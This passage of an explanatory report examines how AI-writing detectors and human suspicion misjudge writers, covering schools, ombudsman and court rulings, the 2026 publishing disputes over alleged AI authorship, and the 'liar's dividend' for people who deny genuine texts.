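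The effect of writing in a second language on perplexity also differs between languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that essays by learners of Czech had a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for essays by native-speaking schoolchildren. The same method reproduced the original pattern in the English essays from 2023, with a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. Learners tend to use a smaller range of words, which lowers perplexity, but they also make grammatical mistakes, which raise it. The mistakes have the larger effect in Czech because it has many more word endings to get wrong. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers.

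Together, these studies show that some free detectors are unusable on second-language writing, and a student usually cannot choose which detector a teacher runs. The studies do not support the claim that all detectors are biased against second-language writers.

### Dialect, autism and race

Evidence on other groups comes almost entirely from free or outdated detectors. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on several kinds of human writing. E5, a small neural detector, recognised 97% of the texts in standard American English as human, but only 71% of those in African American English and 35% of those in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. For RADAR, the figures were 72%, 52% and 25%. ZipPy, which uses text compression, recognised at least 98% of each, though it did very badly on school essays. The dialect texts were short and came from separate collections,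 so dialect may not explain the whole difference. All three researchers work for the company that owns the writing tool Grammarly, and detectors sometimes flag people who use it.

The measured gap in flag rates between autistic writers and others is small. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. An AI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum they posted in, and some of the newer posts may have been machine written.

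OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text flagged under 2% of Reddit posts but 93% of academic manuscripts. It appears to be the same detector that Park and colleagues list as RoBERTa. The kind of writing seems to affect its errors far more than autism does, so a university that relied on an error rate measured on casual posts could badly underestimate how often the detector wrongly flags academic writing.

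Accusations can be biased even when the detection software is not. Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Yet all four detectors that Basu and colleagues tested were slightly more likely to correctly classify essays as human-written when the students were Black than when they were white. Teachers' own suspicions are a plausible reason why Black teenagers reported more false accusations, although their schools may have used other detectors and nobody checked the teenagers' accounts.

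### How schools use the scores

According to a poll cited in NPR's report, more than 40% of American teachers of grades 6 to 12 used a detector during the previous school year. Broward County in Florida is paying Turnitin over $550,000 for three years. Ostovitz's district does not pay for a detector and advises staff not to rely on one, but her teacher used one.

John Grady, a teacher near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. If the score is above 50%, he checks how long the student worked on the document and how many edits they made, then asks the student about it. He estimates that about three quarters of those who used AI admit it and rewrite the essay for less credit. Checking the edit history can give him stronger evidence than the score alone. If a flag is right 60% of the time, the odds that a flagged essay is machine-written are 1.5 to 1. If a nearly empty edit history is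 ten times as common among machine-written essays as among flagged human ones, finding one raises those odds to 15 to 1, or a 94% probability.

Grammar tools often cause disputes. NPR reports that GPTZero flagged an assignment by Zi Shi, an Ohio pupil whose first language is Mandarin. His teacher suggested that Grammarly might be the reason. Shi says he wrote the assignment himself and used Grammarly only to clean it up. The detector may have found real traces of Grammarly, but these would not show that Shi had cheated.

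An investigation can harm students even if the university eventually clears them. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes internal documents from Australian Catholic University that record nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI. The university called those figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed every case based on Turnitin's detector alone, and about a quarter of all referrals. That share is not a false-positive rate, because a university may dismiss a case for lack of proof against a student who did use AI, or uphold one against a student who did not. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on one.

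Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites any sentence they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. The extra effort makes detectors less likely to flag her work, but her teachers learn nothing more about her from it.

### What courts and ombudsmen have decided

Rulings so far have concerned fair procedure more than the accuracy of the software. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles student complaints in England and Wales, and its guidance on AI cases, the *Casework note*, puts the burden of proof on the university. Under this guidance, the university should show the student any detector report, weigh it against other evidence, and consider whether its suspicions might be biased against a disabled student or someone writing in a second language.

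The OIA published several decisions in July 2025 as *AI and academic misconduct*. In one, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described looking up synonyms on Google. The university had not asked for notes or drafts, although its own rules required it to, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and told the university to reconsider, but accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

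In another case, a detector flagged an essay by an autistic student, which the university accepted as the student's own. A later essay by the same student then came under suspicion. The OIA found that the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes and had relied on evidence that it never shared. The university reconsidered the case and cleared the student. If a detector wrongly flags someone's style once, it is likely to do so again, so a second flag against the same writer adds much less evidence than the first.

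In a third decision, the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had told examiners that AI had helped with a dissertation but had not declared this on the required form. The missing declaration was enough for a finding of misconduct, and no detector could have identified it from the dissertation's text.

Orion Newby, an autistic student in his first semester at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay that he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin's detector scored it as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave it a zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. Judge Marber annulled the finding against him and ordered the university to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*,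 2026).

Marber gave several reasons. The professor had later undermined the accusation by emailing Newby to suggest that he remind the university that AI had not written the essay. The university had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice and had ignored the two other detector results. The same official had decided both the case and the appeal. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, so the case does not bar universities from using it.

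The two favourable results deserved consideration but were not necessarily strong evidence. If a free detector passes nearly all human texts but misses half of machine texts, a verdict of "human" is only about twice as likely for a human text as for a machine text. A second detector adds still less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Clearing one's name can be expensive. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) concerns a student who cannot sue anonymously, so contesting the accusation in court also makes it public. Internal appeals are cheaper and sometimes work. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student overturned an F this way.

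### Whether to keep detectors

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) lists UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, the University of Waterloo in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025. Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using detectors as the main evidence of misconduct until somebody has independently validated them. The demand is reasonable, but much of his case against the detectors' accuracy rests on outdated tests from 2023.

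The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, it argues that critics often have poor free detectors in mind and wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation. Staff must consider other evidence before reporting a student, according to Farrago, the student magazine. The student union told the magazine that many allegations after the detector's 2023 launch had reportedly relied on the score alone, and that training and policy reforms in 2025 had improved matters.

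Dropping the software does not end the accusations. Students at Australian Catholic University were still complaining about them months after the university dropped its detector. Muhlbauer describes an instructor at a New York college who suspected a student of cheating because the student wrote better English than they spoke. The instructor eventually accepted the work. This kind of suspicion falls most heavily on second-language writers, and nobody has measured its false-positive rate. A good detector could clear some of these writers if the teacher also treats a negative result as evidence.

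The main argument for detectors is fairness to students who do their own work. If an essay a chatbot wrote in ten seconds gets a higher mark than one a student spent ten hours writing, the honest student loses places and prizes to the student who used the chatbot, and employers learn less from both students' grades. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that false accusations must be avoided but that letting students earn perfect grades with AI would be "very counterproductive".

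Flags in Reagle's course fell to 6% in the semester when he told students that he was running Pangram on every response, checked their version histories and gave zeros for machine-written work. He does not know whether students stopped using AI or hid it better. More students than ever before dropped his courses in the first week that year, and in the spring he received his lowest teaching evaluations since 2019. He concluded that he could not continue this way, and plans to replace the written responses with short questions and quizzes in class from autumn 2027.

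## Suspicion between readers and writers

Unlike Reagle, who had a detector and his students' version histories, most readers have only the text to go on when they decide whether a person wrote it.

### How well people recognise machine text

The first studies found that readers could not reliably tell machine-written text from human writing. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues showed people stories, news articles and recipes, some of them written by GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The readers were right about half the time, and brief training hardly helped. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman got much the same result from 4,600 people who judged self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and lodging sites. These readers took contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human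 author. Machine-written text contains all of these too, so the researchers could pick out machine-written profiles that readers found more human than the real ones.

Readers also tend to make the same mistakes. In *AI;DR*, an essay on readers who stop trusting writers, Furze (2026) recalls that participants in the Airbnb experiment described earlier largely agreed on which profiles to suspect, although people had written all of them. So if a hundred commenters think a text sounds like AI, they may all be using the same rule of thumb, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than the first comment alone.

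Few of those early readers had seen much machine writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers who had, asking them to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was machine-written and to explain their verdicts. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the machine-written ones to disguise them. People who seldom used chatbots did little better than chance. The frequent users noticed words that models use often, but they also considered how formal, original and clear an article was.

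Voting accounts for part of this success. If each of five readers is right 90% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right 99% of the time. A single experienced reader is less reliable than the panel, and people who think they are experienced may be wrong about that. Furze has worked with these models for years and suspects that he is no better than anyone else at spotting their writing. The experiment shows that some people can recognise machine text very well, but an accused writer can't easily tell whether the accuser is one of them.

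### Dashes, "delve" and lists of three

Most public accusations point to particular habits of style. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist interviewed for NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), lists several that can contribute to a positive detector result: the word "delve", frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three, sentences that open with "notably" or "crucially", and questions the writer immediately answers. People had all these habits before language models learned them.

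One such habit is weak evidence that an essay is machine written. Suppose that 60% of machine-written essays and 30% of human ones contain several em dashes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. If one essay in ten is machine written, finding the dashes raises the chance that a given essay is machine written from 10% to 18%. A reader who accuses authors on this evidence alone will be wrong more than four times out of five.

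"Delve" was once a stronger clue. Furze cites a study by Kobak and colleagues of 15 million biomedical abstracts, in which "delves" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. If 13.5% were processed, and the word appeared in 20 of every 1,000 processed abstracts and 1 of every 1,000 others, an abstract containing it would have a 76% chance of having been processed. Word counts are useful for estimating how many scientists use AI, but nearly a quarter of the authors flagged this way would not have used a model. Kobak and colleagues warn against using such counts to conclude that a model was used on an individual text.

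Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence. Five independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would combine to a ratio of 32. But signs are seldom independent. For example, someone who learned to write from newspaper editors may have picked up both dashes and groups of three from them. Detectors and experienced readers do better than a checklist because they weigh many features across a whole piece.

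A clue also becomes less useful once everybody knows about it. People who want to hide their use of AI delete the dashes, and so do honest writers who fear suspicion. If the share of machine-written essays with dashes falls from 60% to 20%, and the share of human ones from 30% to 25%, the ratio of the first share to the second drops from 2 to 0.8. A dash would then be slight evidence that a person wrote the essay.

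### The disputes of 2026

Publishers have ended contracts over suspected AI use. The first large case concerned *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard self-published before Hachette released it in Britain in 2025. Readers complained about its prose for months. Hachette dropped the book in March 2026, shortly after The New York Times approached the company with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Publisher Pulls Horror Novel After Readers Raise Major Problem* reports that Hachette said it had first carried out a "lengthy investigation". The AI detector Pangram estimated that about 78% of the book was machine-written, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese account of a WIRED story.

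Ballard denied using AI herself. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports her saying that an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version had used AI tools. She told The New York Times that this happened without her knowledge and that she was taking legal action. Her denial and the detector's figure could both be correct, since a score for the text does not identify who used the model.

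That July, fourteen publishers competed for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at a university in Dallas. Minotaur, part of Macmillan, won with an offer reported at between $2 million and $4 million for two books. On 29 July, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), his agent withdrew the manuscript. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes the agents' email to publishers, in which they said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved". An editor had raised questions, and the agents said parts of Falade's account then changed. They did not say that AI had written the book, and gave no public evidence for their doubts.

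Falade strongly denies using AI to write the novel and says he used it only for research. The agents said they had checked with him about AI, but he says that nobody asked and that he never agreed to let anyone run the book through detectors. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages, and has hired a lawyer.

The next accusation came from outside the trade, in September, when an X account called "Balance ton Claude" announced that a detector had found *C'était ça ou mourir*, a prize-winning novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, to be almost entirely AI. The News International's *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the essayist Samuel Fitoussi later said he ran the account with others, whom he did not name. The Canadian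 newspaper La Presse then reported that Orélien had plagiarised in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. The organisers of the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, took the novel off their longlist. The Citizen's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026) reports that Orélien was compiling a file with his publishers to prove that he wrote it.

In October Orélien admitted the old plagiarism, calling it "unacceptable mistakes", and denied using AI for the novel, which he said came from his own wounds and those of other migrants. The plagiarism is not direct evidence of who wrote the novel, but it made his word less persuasive when he had to rely on it. Friedman (2026), who writes about the publishing business, says in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* that Boréal, the Canadian publisher that discovered the book, later dropped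 Orélien after finding evidence of AI use in early versions, but she does not describe that evidence.

The same autumn, the AI detector Pangram flagged nearly all of the story that had won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. He responded that the story was "entirely my work", according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

In November a British publisher ran *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, through Pangram and raised concerns with her agent, Sara O'Keefe, who withdrew the book from sale and dropped her. O'Keefe wrote in a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted on Substack, that O'Connor Mertens had stated categorically before signing that she had not used AI. O'Connor Mertens then supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but O'Keefe wrote that a "significant question-mark" remained.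 The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports O'Connor Mertens's statement that the drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself.

In early December a literary blog, Discordia Review, reported that the AI detector Pangram had classified a short story by Larah Luna and a poem by Adam Keith Johnston as 100% AI. The two works had won the literary prizes of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. Another detector, Originality.ai, also rated both as likely to be machine written. Luna said she wrote the story out of grief for her mother, without any help from AI. Johnston said the poem was entirely his own. 송 reports that CBC's rules ban AI-generated text and that finalists sign a declaration that they used none. CBC would not say whether it was reviewing the awards.

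Originality.ai's chief executive, Jon Gillham, added that the company had checked 35 shortlisted stories from 2020 to 2026 and that only Luna's came out as likely AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 34 stories without a flag are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 9% by the 3/*n* rule, and the same detector wrongly flagged about 10% of the human-written fiction in Epoch AI's test.

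### Why doubt is enough

The people who ended these deals did not have to establish who or what wrote the books. An agent or publisher vouches for a manuscript to the next buyer, and can end a deal when doubt about who wrote it makes vouching too risky. American copyright law does not protect purely machine-generated text, so a publisher might pay millions for a book that anyone could copy.

Plagiarism Today argues that Falade's agents must have had serious reservations, because they gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000. A short calculation suggests how large an agent's doubts need to be. Suppose that selling an honest book earns an agent $300,000, and that selling one which later proves to be machine written would cost $2.7 million in lost business. If *p* is the chance that it is machine written, selling is worthwhile only when

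(1 − *p*) × 0.3 > *p* × 2.7,

which means that *p* must be below 10%. With these invented figures, an agent who was 85% sure that the author was honest would still withdraw the book. Giving up the commission is good evidence that an agent had doubts, but not that the agent thought the author guilty.

An author who used a machine could deny it just as easily as one who didn't, so a denial does little to reduce *p*, the probability that the text is machine written. The writer can offer drafts, but editors disagree about how much those prove. Wrongly rejecting a novel harms the writer more than the publisher, which can buy another one.

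Even an accurate detector cannot settle a dispute over a novelist who used a model for research, or whose editor used one, because publishers have not agreed on how much help is too much. Hachette uses AI for work it calls "operational" and admits that the line between this and "creative" work can be hard to draw.

### How writers and readers have changed

Sally McGraw, who has written non-fiction professionally for more than 20 years, told NPR that a prospective client rejected her writing sample after several detectors flagged it, although she had written every word. The client says it based its decision on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose. She has also given up the em dash, which she learned to use in journalism school and says she misses.

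Her missing commas are a poor signal that a human wrote the text, because anyone can ask a chatbot to leave out commas. If the trick became common, honest and dishonest writers would both punctuate slightly worse, and readers would be no better able to tell them apart. According to The Week, Alex Kirshner wrote in Slate that he runs every piece through Pangram before it appears and rewrites his own sentences until it passes. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED that she worries about how a detector will classify the parodies of chatbot conversations in her next book, which is about AI.

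Friedman says that some agents and publishers no longer trust what writers tell them. Publishers have added strict clauses on AI to their contracts, but many writers think that clauses relying on honesty won't stop people who are willing to lie. Two agents interviewed by Publishers Weekly, Jennifer Weltz and Hannah Bowman, want everyone involved to talk openly about how they use AI. Openness would help only if authors could admit to modest use without losing the deal, and the disclosure penalty described earlier gives them reason to doubt that they could.

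Some readers stop reading when they suspect a text was written by AI. They call this "ai;dr", after "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). A Mastodon user proposed the term as a joke in 2024, and Furze traces its spread to February 2026, when a developer asked in a blog post, "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?" These readers object to the lack of effort, even when the writing is good. Bartz has heard of novelists who received many bad Goodreads reviews because their books seemed to read like AI, and of readers who refuse anything published after 2022. Nobody has measured how common this is, and in experiments with personal messages, people still show very little suspicion unless something prompts it.

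A reader who gives up on a suspicious book loses very little, because there are plenty of others. Furze points out that each reader is behaving sensibly, but together they deprive real writers of an audience over punctuation and word choice. Refusing to read anything new hurts first novelists most, because they have no earlier books to show. Established authors at least have work from before 2022, which ChatGPT could not have written.

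### Whether some writers face more suspicion

Falade, who is Black, says his race was partly why his book was scrutinized, and Orélien says he suffered weeks of racist harassment. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, argues that the industry urges everyone to use AI but demands proof of human work when Black writers succeed. Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial Intelligence Allegations* (2026) calls such accusations a modern form of gatekeeping.

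The harassment that Orélien describes is serious whoever wrote the novel, but a few famous disputes cannot show that Black and white authors face unequal suspicion. Showing that would require knowing how many comparable books by each group publishers checked, and how many they dropped. A better test would be to show editors the same pages under different names. The closest evidence is the survey of American teenagers described earlier, in which Black teenagers reported more false accusations, but that survey was about schools.

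Unequal suspicion could arise without a biased detector in at least two ways. One is unequal checking. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts, whoever wrote them, and publishers scan 40% of the honest manuscripts from one group and 20% from another. Out of 1,000 honest authors in each group, the detector will wrongly flag about 2.4 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Scanning every manuscript would remove that difference but raise the number of false flags to 6 in each group.

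Popular cues for spotting machine text can also cast unfair suspicion on some writers. Furze cites reporting by The Guardian that partly traces the early models' vocabulary to Nigerian business English, through the people companies paid to rate the models' answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "delve" appears in 20 of every 1,000 machine texts, 10 of every 1,000 texts by Nigerians and 1 of every 1,000 by Americans. The word is then 20 times as common in machine texts as in Americans' texts, but only twice as common as in Nigerians'. A reader who treats it as equally strong evidence against both groups will wrongly suspect Nigerians far more often.

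### Who should have to prove what

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". It acknowledged that authors can lose contracts and their reputations when detectors wrongly flag their work, and that the whole trade can lose readers' trust when detectors miss machine text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told WIRED that requiring writers to supply extra evidence that they are human is an unreasonable burden. She also asked authors not to accuse each other lightly.

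In CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), Spero, of Pangram, says that AI can be a very useful research tool but asks why he should read a newsletter that its author didn't bother to write. The newsletter company Substack now lets readers scan posts with Pangram, a feature one critic summed up as "guilty until proven human". Chris Best, a Substack founder, argues that constant doubt about what is real also hurts writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. Both companies benefit commercially from this view.

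Spero makes a good case that readers can reasonably want to know how a text was written and use a detector to help decide what to read, but it doesn't follow that they should publish the result. Cancelling a subscription over a wrong score does the writer little harm, but publicly posting that score with the writer's name may end a career. The journalist Derek Thompson takes a similar position in Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026), where he supports cleaning up machine-written junk but fears witch hunts.

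Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, has a rule: "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but thinks that overwhelmed editors could use some of them if they check the findings. The rule makes sense because an accusation needs more evidence than a rejection. An editor who turns down almost every story anyway can decline one on a modest suspicion. If publicly accusing an honest writer is 19 times as bad as letting a machine-written story pass, an accuser should be at least 95% sure.

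A writer who is quietly rejected, however, never hears the reason and so cannot answer it. Friedman says that agents and publishers largely use Pangram, so if it wrongly flags someone's style, one publisher after another could reject that person because of the same error. If editors' mistakes were unrelated, the next magazine might take the story.

Clarke's rule also comes too late once an editor has signed a contract or a jury has awarded a prize. Falade's agents never accused him of using AI to write the novel, but newspapers reported the withdrawal and the public drew its own conclusions. David Gaertner, who teaches literature at the University of British Columbia, told reporters covering the CBC dispute that prize organisers should state in advance what evidence a challenged writer may offer, who will judge it, and when the matter is closed. Without such rules, he said, people are asking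 Johnston, a poet, to expose his private life to rebut the claim.

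## The liar's dividend: denying words that are genuine

An honest novelist's denial of using AI persuades few people, because a novelist who had used it would say the same. This uncertainty also helps people disown words they did write. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named that benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019), which dealt with fabricated video and audio. As the public learns how convincing such fakes can be, a person caught in a genuine recording can more easily claim it is fake. Chesney and Citron therefore expected the dividend to grow in proportion to the success of public education about fakes. The same reasoning applies to a letter, an email or a screenshot of a text message.

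### How an empty denial can work

If a local paper prints a screenshot of a message in which a councillor mocks people whose homes have flooded, a reader who thinks that one such screenshot in twenty is forged gives it a 95% chance of being genuine. The chance stays at 95% after the councillor calls it a fake if every councillor would do so, whether or not they wrote the message, because the denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

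A year later, after many news stories about forged messages, the same reader thinks that eight screenshots in twenty are forgeries. Another councillor's denial of a message is just as uninformative, but the reader now gives the message only a 60% chance of being genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) measures the liar's dividend as the doubt that remains about a genuine recording, which in this example has grown from 5% to 40%. The added doubt is justified if forgeries really have become that common, but if they are still one in twenty, the news stories have given liars an unjustified advantage.

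A denial is some evidence of innocence if some guilty people confess. Suppose that half of them do, while innocent people always deny. A denial is then twice as likely from an innocent councillor as from a guilty one. It raises the trusting reader's estimate of the chance of a forgery from 5% to about 10%, and the suspicious reader's from 40% to 57%. Guilty councillors therefore gain more from denying when suspicion is high. As more of them deny, the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1, but any who confess still give up the remaining doubt.

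### What the experiments found

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each experiment used real scandals in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a report based on its transcript.

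In four of the studies, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two false denials written by the researchers. One stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. The other blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations.

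| Evidence of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four studies combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first study, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw either denial, 32–34% said this. Blaming opponents worked best on members of the politician's own party, but it also raised support among members of the other party by 0.17, close to the 0.2 that political psychologists consider a medium-sized effect.

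It is less clear whether people believed the denials. Only the fifth study, where the question was whether the politician "really said" the words, found a clear change in belief. In that study, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had said them, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two denials. The earlier studies used a vaguer question about believing "the story", which might have meant the scandal or the politician's account of it. Some participants may also have rewarded a politician for fighting back.

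The third study, with 2,996 people, compared the "nobody can know" denial with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The "nobody can know" denial produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced 0.06 more than the plain denial, but that difference could have been chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the dividend may be no larger today than it was in the past. They ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot, so a denial could work against text without readers knowing about language models.

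### Why text is easier to disown

Anyone could always type words under someone else's name, but a forger of video also has to get the voice, the face and many other details right. This probably explains much of the contrast in the table, although the experiments did not isolate this factor. In the video condition, the politician had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas in the text condition the politician only had to call a story false. The text was also a report of spoken words, so the studies did not test how people react when politicians deny letters or messages they wrote.

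Readers also seem to give fake text less weight than fake video. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fabricated evidence of a scandal involving an innocent politician. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. If a written accusation does little to convince people, it is not surprising that a denial can undo much of its effect.

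Checking is harder for text too. If nobody signs their recordings digitally, the formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reduces to

chance that an item is genuine if a detector passes it = (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *π*)(1 − *f*) + *π*(1 − *s*)],

where *π* is the share of items that are forgeries, *f* is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags, and *s* is the share of forgeries that it catches. With 40% forgeries, a video detector that catches 90% of them and flags nothing genuine would raise the chance from 60% to 94%. A detector of machine writing offers much less help with the councillor's message. If somebody who disliked the councillor typed the forgery by hand, *s* is 0 and the chance stays at 60%. And if the councillor had a chatbot draft a message and then sent it, the detector would flag a message that really did come from the councillor.

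Video may be losing its advantage. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of an American politician slurring words, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake. The two politicians in the study scored 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability after the lie, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

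This is a large difference, but the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the apology itself may have caused part of the gap. The researchers estimated that only about a sixth of the effect came from people judging the video more likely to be fake. Partisanship can produce doubt even without a denial. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician was from their own party.

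### "I never wrote that"

The simplest way to deny a text is to say that somebody else wrote it. In October 2025 Politico published offensive group-chat messages that it attributed to Paul Ingrassia, President Trump's nominee to lead the Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog agency. According to The Star's *Watch those texts!* (2025), his lawyer, Edward Andrew Paltzik, responded that leaked messages are extremely difficult to authenticate "in this age of AI". Deseret News (2025) reports that Paltzik also said the texts, if authentic, were clearly satire.

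Paltzik's remark about AI would be equally true whether or not Ingrassia had written the messages, so it is no evidence either way. *Ingrassia withdraws nomination after racist texts* (Lippman, 2025) reports that several Republican senators still came out against Ingrassia, who withdrew the day after the story appeared. The senators, like the literary agents in the previous section, could act on their own judgement without waiting for proof. Ingrassia later sued Politico for $150 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former Trump nominee embroiled in leaked text controversy sues Politico for $150M*.

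In September 2024, CNN reported that Mark Robinson, then lieutenant governor of North Carolina and a candidate for governor, had posted racist and sexual comments on a pornography site in the 2000s. CNN had found his full name, picture and known email address on the profile, according to The Advocate. Robinson denied writing the posts, blamed hackers and sued. He argued in the lawsuit that earlier data breaches had exposed his name, date of birth, passwords and email address, WCCB Charlotte reports.

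Such breaches would make it easier for an impostor to use Robinson's details, so the details are weaker evidence that he wrote the posts. But the age of the posts counts against an impostor, who would have had to start many years before Robinson ran for governor unless somebody altered the site's records. Robinson lost the election and then dropped the lawsuit, and no court decided who wrote the posts. Courthouse News reports that he still denies writing them.

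People who deny having written something are sometimes telling the truth. In November 2026 an image circulated on X of an open letter in which Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, supposedly apologised to Elon Musk. Lead Stories' *Gina Hinojosa Did NOT Apologize To Elon Musk In 'Open Letter'* (2026) concluded that the letter was fabricated. Three online tools suggested that AI had made the image, the letter misspelled "governor", and Lead Stories found no established news outlet that had reported it. The lack of coverage is probably the strongest evidence, because a real open letter from a governor-elect to Musk would almost certainly have made the news.

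Even genuine words can be attributed to the wrong person. In October 2026 an X account claimed that the politician Marco Rubio had written an email to Jeffrey Epstein that ended with "Love ya". Lead Stories' *Epstein Files Email Ending In 'Love Ya'* (2026) found no evidence that Rubio wrote it. Someone had blacked out the sender's name and signature before the email was released, and the remaining text did not identify the author.

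### When the denial fails

Denials can also backfire. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies on X to Ardol, a Sudanese public figure who had called a damaging recording AI-generated. Most commenters rejected his explanation. They pointed to the voice and to inside jokes and local jargon they thought no AI could produce, and some cited his bad reputation. Many told him to stand by what he had said. People who reply to a controversial post are not a representative sample, but their reasoning shows why a denial is riskier for someone the audience already distrusts.

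Jokes and jargon can help identify the author of a text message. They are weaker evidence than they once were, because a language model can imitate a person's style from a few samples. A forger from the same circle would also know the jokes already. Evidence from outside the text is usually better. Phone records, digital signatures, the other half of the conversation and testimony from the recipients can tie words to a sender.

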